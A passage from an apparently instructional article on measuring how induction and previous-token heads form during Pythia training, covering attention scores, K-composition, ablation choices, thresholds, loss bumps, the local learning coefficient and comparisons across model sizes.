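        "previous": A[..., t, t - 1].mean(dim=(1, 3)),
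        "first copy": loss[:, 1:T].mean(),
        "second copy": loss[:, T + 1:].mean(),
    }
```

Each score is a table of 12 layers by 12 heads. The code draws from 9,000 token numbers, so the baselines are ln(9,000), about 9.1, and ln(50), about 3.9. It excludes the first token of each copy from the losses because the model has no evidence at the start of the second copy that the sequence is repeating. Including that token would add about 0.2 to the second-copy loss of even a perfect induction model.

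The student also has to decide whether to put a special token at the start of each sequence. Nanda's small models were trained with one and will probably fail without it. The reason to include one with Pythia is that many heads attend mainly to the first position when they are otherwise inactive. Xu found no such heads in Pythia 1B at step 512, but they made up more than half of all heads by the end of training. If the sequence starts with a special token, these heads attend to it instead of to one of the random tokens. The student should make the same choice at every checkpoint.

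These resting heads also slightly inflate the notebook's score. Its code reads a whole diagonal of the attention table, which has T + 1 entries when there is no start token. The extra entry is the attention from the last token of the first copy to the first token. A head that always rests on the first position therefore scores 1/51, about 0.02, without doing any induction. This error grows during training as more heads come to rest on the first position. The loop above avoids it by selecting only positions in the second copy.

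### What happens in Pythia-160M and 410M

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, ran this kind of exercise on 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. The previous-token and induction scores stayed near 0.01 for the first 0.5 billion tokens, up to about step 256. The previous-token score then rose to 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 in both models.

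Induction scores, the difference in loss between the two copies, and the connections between the heads all changed in the same window, between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Li describes previous-token attention as rising first, as one would expect, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But the window runs only from about step 512 to step 2,000, and EleutherAI saved just one checkpoint between those two, so the data give only a coarse order of events. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining Pythia-14M with a checkpoint every 100 steps because the public checkpoints were too far apart for this purpose.

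### Measuring the wiring between heads

High scores in two heads do not prove that one uses the other's output. The K-composition score measures this link from the weights alone. The Bau Lab distinguishes K-composition from Q-composition and V-composition, in which the later head reads the earlier head's output through its queries or values instead of its keys.

Two matrices summarise what a head does. One, M, combines the query and key weights and determines the attention score between any two positions. The other, usually written W_OV, combines the value and output weights and determines what the head writes into the residual stream. If an earlier head writes in the directions that a later head's keys read, multiplying the later head's M by the earlier head's W_OV gives a large result. Elhage and colleagues divide the size of this product by the sizes of the two matrices:

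K-composition = ‖M W_OV‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the earlier head writes only in directions that don't affect the later head's keys, the result is zero. Random matrices overlap somewhat by chance, so a single value means little. Li instead ranked all the earlier heads by their overlap with each induction head.

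In the finished Pythia-410M, head 5.2 (head 2 in layer 5, counting both from zero) has the highest previous-token score. Li tested three induction heads, in layers 8, 10 and 11, and head 5.2 ranked first for each, out of 128, 160 and 176 earlier heads. This is strong evidence of a connection because the ranking does not depend on the random-token test that identified the heads. The ranking does not measure how much information passes along the connection when the model runs, which Li leaves to future work.

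### Trying to identify the head in advance

Li also asked whether the head that will become the previous-token head stands out before it starts working, and registered this question before downloading any checkpoints. Li used each head's weight spectrum (the eigenvalues of M) and related measures. Pythia's rotary embeddings rotate part of each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. To attend to the token before and not the one after, a head needs weights that distinguish earlier positions from later ones, and Li could measure signs of this in the weights.

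In the finished models, the strongest previous-token heads rank high on these measures. Before formation, every head looked like a random matrix. At step 512, previous-token attention had already reached 0.37, but the head that became the previous-token head was still in the bottom 4 per cent of its model's heads on the rotary measure. By step 1,000 it was in the top 10 per cent. The answer to the registered question was therefore no, and a student who used this measure to pick the most promising head at step 512 would have missed the right one.

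The trace is not essential for induction either. Li trained two-layer models on a task that requires induction, with a penalty that forced the directional part of the rotary weights to zero. Formation took about 1.4 times as long, but the models still learned the task and formed strong previous-token and induction heads.

Some evidence suggests that future induction heads, unlike previous-token heads, are partly predictable. Şahin and colleagues trained a 1B model with Pythia's configuration and took the output of layer 4 at step 5,000, when that layer contained previous-token heads. They inserted this output into the same model at step 0, when its weights were random. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads were among the top five at the end of training. Random weights may make some heads slightly better suited to induction, but this shows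 only when another part of the model supplies the information they need. The main result comes from one run, and the scores are far below those of a trained induction head.

### When a high score misleads

The induction score measures attention, but Olsson and colleagues require an induction head both to attend to the right token and to make it more likely. A head can do the first without the second. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for attention and only 0.20 for copying, and on ordinary text it helped with translation. In the 1B model that Şahin and colleagues trained, two of the ten heads with the highest induction scores made the right token less likely.

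*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides further evidence that attention is only part of the mechanism. It searches for training examples that strengthen induction heads, and a search based on attention alone worked less well than one that also considered what the head writes.

A direct check is to convert a head's output into next-token predictions and see whether they favour the attended token. Aoyama and colleagues found that this measure closely tracked the induction score. But it misses what the head contributes through later layers, so a low value does not rule out an induction head.

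Testing on random tokens is another limitation. As the online post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out, random tokens are unlike anything in the training data, and heads that score well on them also do things the standard account omits. A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, gives an idea of how much that account omits. Scherlis replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of each head's usefulness survived. Perfect previous-token attention preserved 99 per cent. For an induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token preserved about 65 per cent, and including longer matches added another 10.

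The most direct way to test whether a head matters is to ablate it. The student sets the head's value vectors to zero with a hook, a short function that TransformerLens runs during the forward pass, and then measures the loss on the second copy again.

Li ran a more selective ablation on all 384 heads of Pythia-410M, removing only the part of each head's rotary attention that distinguishes earlier positions from later ones. For head 5.2, the loss on the induction task rose from 0.52 to 2.24. Other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5 showed almost no effect. Li suggests that several heads may do the same job, so removing one would change little. A small effect is then weak evidence that a head is irrelevant, so it is worth ablating similar heads together.

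To test whether a head matters on real text, the student can repeat the ablation on passages from the Pile and compare its effect on tokens that complete a pair already seen in the passage, such as "Potter" in the second "Harry Potter", with its effect on all other tokens. Ablating an induction head should mainly affect predictions of the first group. These tokens are common; Şahin and colleagues found that they made up 31.7 per cent of their training data.

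Some of those pairs, such as "of the", are easy to predict without induction. Redwood Research's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* deals with this by selecting examples that end in certain tokens, chosen because induction helps predict the next token much more than knowing which pairs are common does.

Overall loss is a poor way to detect induction heads. In the TransformerLens notebook, Nanda zeroes one first-layer head in GPT-2 Small, and the loss on a single sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45, even though a first-layer head cannot be a standard induction head.

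### Choosing an ablation

Zeroing a head's output can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Şahin and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over 10,000 samples from the Pile. The student should recalculate this average at each checkpoint, because a head's typical output changes as the model trains.

They also ablated heads only at the last position of the input. A previous-token head acts earlier, when it marks the first copy, so removing it everywhere hurts the prediction at the end and makes it look like an induction head. Removing it only at the last position leaves the marks in place, so any damage comes from heads that act at the moment of prediction. To study previous-token heads, the student should instead ablate them at every position.

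The method that Olsson and colleagues used for their main results is also unsuitable for measuring previous-token heads. It removes a head's output but holds the attention patterns of later heads fixed. A previous-token head helps mainly by changing where later heads attend, so this method hides its contribution.

In the companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu ablated three induction heads in the finished Pythia 1B, one in layer 4 and two in layer 7. This lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the right token from its original 4.05 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers raised accuracy slightly, to 4.40 per cent. The drop therefore came from losing the induction heads, not from general damage to those layers.

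The starting accuracy is low partly because of the test. Xu's inputs are 256 tokens long and repeat only one pair, so the model has one token to match. Şahin and colleagues repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens, and their 1B model completed it correctly 93.7 per cent of the time at step 5,000. Graphs should not plot results from the two kinds of input on the same axis.

### Where to set the threshold

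Olsson and colleagues describe induction scores as a continuum, with a clear group of heads well above chance. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold to date when a head forms. Suppose a head scores 0.03, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80 at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. A threshold of 0.05 dates it to step 512, a threshold of 0.5 to step 1,000, and a threshold of 0.7 to step 2,000. The choice of threshold alone moves the date from 1.07 to 4.19 billion training tokens.

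The number of heads is just as sensitive to how they are measured. Xu counts a head in Pythia 1B if its attention to the target is at least 50 times the baseline, a weight of roughly 0.16 to 0.2, and finds three in the finished model. Şahin and colleagues trained a model of the same design, in which 12 of the 128 heads passed 0.8 at some point and then declined. The stricter threshold gave the larger number because the inputs and stages of training were different.

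Aoyama and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by fitting three straight lines to the highest induction score over time, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. They date emergence to the point where the first two lines meet. Their own models had 30 checkpoints within the first billion tokens. Pythia has so few checkpoints during the rise that a single measurement could noticeably shift the fitted point. Plotting the full curve and giving the dates for two or three thresholds is more informative than giving a single date.

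Ablation can show whether an induction-score threshold marks a real difference between heads. At a given checkpoint, the student ranks the heads by induction score and removes them one after another, starting with the highest, measuring the second-copy loss each time. If the loss stops rising after the third head, a threshold just below that head's score is reasonable. If it keeps rising, that threshold leaves out heads that matter. Xu's tests of OLMoE, a model that activates only part of its weights for each token, also found that heads outside the selected set mattered. Removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 4.80 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 3.50. Xu's explanation is that those layers contain many other heads with related functions.

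### Heads that the finished model no longer shows

Xu found that the early and final sets of induction heads overlap by only about a third, so following only the final set backwards can make induction seem to form later or more gradually than it did. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a form of compensation in Pythia-160M, with some heads weakening while others grow stronger, so a falling score in one head need not mean that the model is losing the skill. The loop above avoids the problem by saving the scores of all 144 heads every time.

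To test for missing heads, the student can ablate all the final induction heads together at an early checkpoint. If the second-copy loss stays well below the crude baseline of 3.9, other heads must be performing induction at that stage. Ablating the heads with the highest scores at that checkpoint should raise the loss much further.

Ablating each of the 144 heads separately at ten checkpoints takes 1,440 runs, or ten hours at the 25 seconds per run estimated earlier for a laptop. Testing only the ten highest-scoring heads at each checkpoint takes about 40 minutes. The full set is practical on a graphics processor.

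## Loss bumps and how to test for a phase change

Olsson and colleagues used the term "phase change" for a short stretch of early training in which several properties of their models changed together, and the change was large enough to show in the overall training loss. Induction scores usually stay low at first, climb steeply and then level off, but a steep climb in that one score is not enough to count as a phase change in their sense.

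### What the original study measured

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half of them without MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. Six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The other 16 were small models trained on a different collection of text or given an altered attention mechanism. The small models were trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. The larger ones had 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

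Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 50th, so a model that makes good use of earlier text has a negative score. The size of the score was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion and stayed there. At that level, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

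The choice of tokens 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results. Surprisingly, the final score was almost the same in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage, which the score doesn't measure. The score can therefore show whether the change has happened, but it is a poor way to rank models of different sizes.

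Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss had a bump there. A loss curve normally flattens steadily, and this one did so everywhere else. Such a bump can form without the loss rising, if its fall speeds up again. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

To see how individual predictions changed, the researchers also recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage. They plotted each checkpoint as a point on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists of numbers differ most. The path through these points turned sharply during the window.

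Predictions of individual tokens show what changed during the turn. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict. "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The second result is particularly useful evidence because almost any kind of learning could improve a prediction, but induction would also cause this specific mistake.

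### Moving the change with smeared keys

To test whether the shared timing reflected a cause, Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In these "smeared key" models, an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head in an earlier layer, because it could mix the key at position *j* with the one before it:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

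Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at each position comes almost entirely from the previous token. A query for B then matches the position just after B, so a single layer can perform induction.

One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked, and two-layer models with smeared keys improved at it earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that this adds to the evidence from ablation because removing a head from a finished model shows whether that model needs it, but not whether the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

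The intervention is not perfectly selective, since smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that uses the previous token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) isolates the mechanism more completely, in a minimal model whose training can be described by 19 numbers. Three of them together form an induction head, and the loss fell as they grew. When only these three could change, the head emerged slightly sooner, so induction in this simple setting did not require changes in the other 16.

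Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence by type of model. The table gives the strongest evidence they had for each claim:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads provide most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

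The strong ratings depend mainly on ablations, which were run only on small models because of the cost. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is based on timing and on similarity to the small models. Larger models have many more heads, and other combinations of heads across layers might form in the same window and contribute more than induction heads do.

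The ablations also exposed a weakness in the score. Removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, probably because some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or earlier text. When an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, earlier text can improve its predictions more. A student who ablates heads should therefore look at the losses on both tokens as well as the difference between those losses.

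### Looking for the bump in Pythia

A student may well see no bump in Pythia's loss. In Li's measurements, induction formed between about steps 512 and 2,000, and only one checkpoint was released between those two. Loss values from these three checkpoints are too few to reveal a short bump, however accurately the student measures them.

The small models in the original study had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, or about 50 across a window of 2.5 billion. The larger models' checkpoints were no more closely spaced than Pythia's. Four of the six larger models had checkpoints at about 1.07, 2.15 and 4.29 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues warn that the shape of the large models' curves is harder to judge.

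A log of the training loss at every step would fill the gaps, but no published study of induction heads in Pythia appears to use one. A third party, pretraining-playground, has a public 3.37 TB collection on Hugging Face called *pythia-training-metrics*, but it is not EleutherAI's own loss log. Its latest update concerns gradients and it may not contain the loss, which is worth checking before downloading it.

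Logs can also start too late to show an early change in loss. In an online thread about GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model, BlancheMinerva asks why its loss curve lacks an initial "burn-in" period visible in a plot from OpenAI. The period ended at around 20 million tokens, before the first logged value at step 300.

The most practical substitute is Dahiya and Blondin's retrained Pythia-160M, which has 31 loss values between steps 500 and 2,000. Any bump in those values would belong to that run, not to the released model.

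Even a clear bump would be hard to interpret because the learning-rate warm-up can also bend the loss curve. Developers usually start training with very small weight adjustments and then increase them. In Pythia, this warm-up takes the first 1 per cent of training and ends at step 1,430, after 3 billion tokens, in the middle of the range where induction heads form.

The original study has the same problem. Olsson and colleagues write that the phase change does not seem to match any scheduled change in training, but when describing their small models they say that the warm-up overlaps with it. The warm-up covered the first 1.5 billion tokens, and they place the phase change in these models at "approximately 13 billion tokens". That must be a misprint for 1–3 billion, since the models trained on only about 10 billion.

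The models with smeared keys are the best answer to this objection. They followed the same schedule as the ordinary small models, but the change still came earlier, so the schedule alone cannot determine its timing. A student could test whether the schedule still has some influence by training two small models with the same seed and data but warm-ups of different lengths. If the bump moves with the end of the warm-up, the schedule is at least partly responsible.

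### Testing for a phase change

Researchers use "phase change" loosely. Aoyama and colleagues treat it as a synonym for "emergence" and "phase transition". *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) borrows from physics and describes Pythia-1.4B as moving from a "drifting phase" to a "working phase" across 19 checkpoints. For a student exercise, the signs in the Bau Lab's notes are more practical, but applying them takes care.

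The measures should be as independent as possible. The induction score and the loss on the second copy come from the same random tokens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and the in-context learning score on ordinary text. If the induction score and second-copy loss change abruptly while the in-context learning score and overall loss change smoothly, the model has suddenly acquired a narrow skill without a wider change in its behaviour.

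The in-context learning score needs far more text than the induction test because it uses only two tokens from each passage. If the loss on a single token had a standard deviation of 3 nats across passages, the score's standard error with 50 passages would be 0.6 nats, larger than the whole effect. It would be 0.13 nats with 1,000 passages and 0.04 with the 10,000 that Olsson and colleagues used. Using the same passages at every checkpoint and averaging over neighbouring tokens both reduce the noise in comparisons over time. At the laptop speed estimated earlier, 1,000 passages of 512 tokens would take about 43 minutes per checkpoint, so a graphics processor is better suited to this measurement.

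The same change can look sudden or gradual depending on the time axis. A logarithmic axis stretches early changes and compresses late ones. The rise from step 512 to step 2,000 takes up 1 per cent of a linear axis that ends at step 143,000, but more than 11 per cent of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. A change between steps 100,000 and 120,000 takes up 14 per cent of the linear axis and only 1.5 per cent of the logarithmic one. Nanda warns that changes look sharper on a logarithmic axis, but for Pythia this is true only after about step 12,000. Induction heads form well before that, so a linear plot exaggerates how suddenly they form.

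Nanda also points out that accuracy tends to look more abrupt than loss. An invented data set shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a student tests a model on 100 prompts, each with one correct next token. The strongest wrong answer always has a probability of 0.2, so the model is right whenever the correct token has a log-probability above −1.61. At each checkpoint, the correct tokens' log-probabilities are spread evenly within 0.2 of their average:

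| Step | Average log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.5 | 0% |
| 256 | −3.0 | 0% |
| 512 | −2.5 | 0% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | −1.5 | 77% |
| 4,000 | −1.0 | 100% |
| 8,000 | −0.5 | 100% |

The accuracy curve looks like a phase change, with 77 per cent of the rise between two neighbouring checkpoints, steps 1,000 and 2,000. The log-probability rises by the same amount in every gap, 17 per cent of the total. The only unusual change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 was that most of the correct tokens became more probable than their strongest rival. If the log-probability had jumped from −3.2 to −1.1 in that gap, 70 per cent of its rise would have been there, and the two measures would have agreed.

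It is still worth plotting the log-probability on both a logarithmic and a linear axis. It forms an almost straight line on the logarithmic axis, but on the linear axis it climbs steeply and then flattens, with half the rise in the first 11 per cent of the period. Nanda recommends showing both kinds of measure and both kinds of axis. A jump that appears only in accuracy is less convincing evidence of a phase change, but it can still matter to anyone who uses the model's top answer.

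The last part of the test is to repeat the run with other seeds. Each of the 34 models in the original study had a single run, and all models trained on a given dataset received the text in the same order. The study therefore shows that the change recurs across architectures and sizes, but not how much its timing varies by chance. Each seed is best plotted as a separate curve, because if every run jumps at a different step, their average will rise gradually and hide how sudden each change was.

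A claim about Pythia's weights shows why these checks are useful. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, an online post about the early Pythia release, describes a "phase transition" near step 20,000. At every model size the post covers, the weights that produce queries, keys and values shifted from a bell-shaped distribution to one with heavier tails. The evidence is weight statistics from one run per size, with no matching change in behaviour. Conjecture suggests that the learning-rate schedule, possibly the end of the warm-up, might explain other changes around the same step. If the early models had the same 1 per cent warm-up as the current ones, it ended long before step 20,000.

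### Changes the loss does not show

A skill that lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in 1,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.003 nats, so even a sudden change can leave the loss curve smooth. Nanda expects that most circuits form suddenly and that many small jumps add up to a smooth curve, but this is still a conjecture. Better predictions on some tokens, as in "Dursleys", can also cancel out worse predictions on others, as in "Mrs Potter".

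One way to find hidden changes is to save the loss on several thousand fixed tokens at every checkpoint and list the tokens whose loss changes most between neighbouring checkpoints. The student then has to work out what these tokens have in common. To avoid rediscovering known changes, Nanda suggests looking beyond the first two principal components or using only checkpoints after the induction bump.

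In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training, its predictions on typical inputs kept improving while its predictions on unusually large inputs got worse. A test loss based on typical inputs would show only the improvement. Hoogland and colleagues detected this period with a measure that doesn't require knowing in advance which ability will change.

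### The local learning coefficient

That measure is the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely a model's weights can move without raising the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows the idea. If the loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below a small number ε fill a circle of area πε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. If the loss is x² alone, *y* can take any value, and the settings fill a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε 100 times smaller now makes the area only 10 times smaller. The local learning coefficient, λ, is the power of ε that governs this shrinking, so it is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. More generally, the volume V of low-loss settings behaves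 like this as ε approaches zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here *c* is a constant and *m*, called the multiplicity, is 1 in both examples. A direction adds ½ to λ if the loss rises as a square along it and ¼ if the loss rises as a fourth power. A free direction adds nothing. Researchers call a loss surface degenerate if it has many free or nearly free directions. A low λ means high degeneracy, which researchers often interpret as a sign of a simpler solution.

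Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a language model, so researchers sample it. They start from a checkpoint and take many small steps that combine the usual move towards lower loss, random noise and a pull back towards the starting weights. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

estimated λ = nβ × (average sampled loss − checkpoint loss)

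In this formula, *n* is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If the pull back is weak, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds an average of 1/(2nβ) to the sampled loss. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, which matches the definition.

The theory also suggests why learning might proceed in stages. A Bayesian learner, which weighs up all possible settings of the weights, approximately favours the region with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 10 higher. The learner favours the simple solution until *n* reaches about 9,100, and the complex one after that. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, and Hoogland and colleagues say the connection between the two is not yet understood.

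They estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. Wherever the curve briefly levelled off, they marked the boundary of a stage, and they then looked for changes in the model that matched:

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
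| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No major change found |

Other seeds gave similar divisions. The heads that would become previous-token and induction heads began to connect through their weights during LM2, before the connection was visible in their attention patterns. An exercise that measures only attention would therefore date the start of the circuit too late. The coefficient also fell during LM3, as if the model were becoming simpler while part of the induction circuit formed. The Bayesian example above would lead us to expect a rise, and Hoogland and colleagues don't have a full explanation for the fall.

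In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to individual heads by letting the sampler move only one head's weights. Heads with the same function had similar curves over training. In the second layer, heads that follow simple rules, such as induction, ended with low values, while heads that memorise many common token sequences ended with high ones.

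The two induction heads finished with almost identical scores on ordinary text, but one scored clearly higher on code. Ablating that head mostly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had specialised. A random-token test could not have revealed this difference.

The estimates have serious limitations. The theory applies at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is probably not at one. Wang and colleagues note that nobody knows the true value for a transformer, although they have some confidence in the ranking of heads. The estimates also take a lot of compute because, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the samplers need many passes through the data to settle.

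### Applying the coefficient to Pythia

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the coefficient at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To check the estimates independently, they rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5. A more complex model should need more values. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Both rose during training. This suggests that the estimates reflect a real property of the models, but it doesn't identify when any particular circuit forms. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the results are sensitive to the sampler's settings.

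*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses similar sampling to measure how the losses on different tokens vary together. In Pythia, the relationship between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at about step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Li's attention scores, however, were still near zero at step 256. The earlier signal may reflect preparatory changes like the early connections in the two-layer model, or a cruder use of repetition that does not require induction heads. An ablation at those early checkpoints would help distinguish between these explanations.

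The most detailed test so far gives reason for caution. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined all 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints. They first used ablations and other interventions to find 26 components that help the model match brackets, so that they could compare the geometry with these findings.

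Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so its estimates were not really local. Pulling the weights back toward their original values strongly enough to prevent this made the result depend almost entirely on the pull itself. They instead restricted their samples to weight settings that preserved the predictions, and separately calculated how steeply the loss curves around each component's weights.

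Changes in this curvature tracked changes in the effect of ablating the component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But each component's curvature correlated almost as strongly, at 0.50, with the typical ablation effect across the whole model, so most of the agreement reflected a shared trend. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the coefficient itself, was more specific to each component. However, its correlation with changes in the ablation effect was only 0.09 for the 26 bracket-matching components, compared with 0.47 for the others.

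The method was therefore least informative about the components whose development a student would most want to follow. Its agreement with ablation also depended on the text used in the test. At the final checkpoint, a sampled estimate of the coefficient ranked components much as ablation did on artificial strings of brackets, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

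## Comparing model sizes and random seeds

To compare model sizes, a student runs the same measurement at the same training steps on several Pythia models and plots one curve per model against tokens. The models share a tokenizer, so the repeated random sequences from the induction exercise work on all of them. They were also trained on the same number of tokens per step, so a plot against steps has the same shape as a plot against tokens. If batch size differed between models, two curves could line up on one of these plots and be far apart on the other.

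### Four tasks in models of different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this kind. The researchers tracked the circuits behind four simple tasks as five Pythia models, from 70M to 2.8B parameters, trained. For the 6.9B and 12B models they measured only performance, because finding circuits would have taken too much compute.

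| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | 200 |

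For the first two tasks, the score is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A logit is the model's raw output for a token, before the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities. The other two tasks have several acceptable answers, so their score is a difference in total probability.

To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues paired each prompt with an altered version that calls for a different answer. In the first task, the altered version has Mary giving the drink, so the answer becomes "John". If a connection between two components matters, replacing its signal with the one from the altered prompt should make the model less likely to give the original answer. Testing every connection directly would have been too slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They then ranked the connections by estimated effect and kept the smallest top-ranked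 set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

Every model except the 70M one reached roughly the same final performance, as expected, since the tasks were chosen to be easy enough for small models. More surprisingly, extra parameters stopped speeding up learning beyond a certain size. All models above 70M learned the pronoun task at about the same rate, and all models above 160M learned the greater-than task at about the same rate. On indirect object identification, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models were about as slow as the 160M one.

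The attention heads that support these tasks also appeared at similar points:

| Type of head | What it does | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated pattern | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Finds an item in a series, such as "Thursday", and favours the next one | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Attends to the right name and copies it | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
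| Copy suppression | Lowers the probability of an earlier token that the model already favours | In the same period, with varying speed and strength |

The greater-than ability followed immediately after the induction heads, and indirect object identification appeared with the name-mover heads or just after them.

"Similar" is imprecise here because only three checkpoints lie between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The gap between steps 512 and 1,000 can also hide a large difference. If one model formed its induction heads at 1.1 billion tokens and another at 2 billion, the heads would first be visible at step 1,000 in both.

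Students can also use the curves to compare timing across models, but not strength, because Tigges and colleagues added up the scores of the heads in each circuit and rescaled the total for each model. They warn that circuits found before a model can do the task mean little, so the earliest part of each curve depends on an unreliable choice of heads. Students can avoid relying on that choice by scoring every head at every checkpoint.

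### The heads change but the method stays the same

In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance stayed steady through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the model still solved indirect object identification in the same way. In the finished 160M model, induction heads help detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name-mover heads and steer them towards "Mary", which they copy. Copy suppression heads make "John" less likely.

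For each of these stages, the researchers ablated the relevant heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have supplied the same signal. They did this at every checkpoint of the 160M model after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of the 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B models. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final stage. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

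This is good evidence that the known method persists, although ratios of this size don't rule out other ways of reaching the answer. The larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated tokens and are absent from the 160M circuit. Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and number of components ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. The method itself was tested on only one task.

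Head 4.6 in one model does not correspond to head 4.6 in another, so it makes more sense for a developmental exercise to compare what groups of heads do.

### Later evidence on size

Aoyama and colleagues reached a similar result for induction heads. They fitted an equation that uses batch size, context size and model size to predict the step at which the highest induction score starts to rise. Only model size made no significant difference, so they dropped it. The models they studied ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest were Pythia models.

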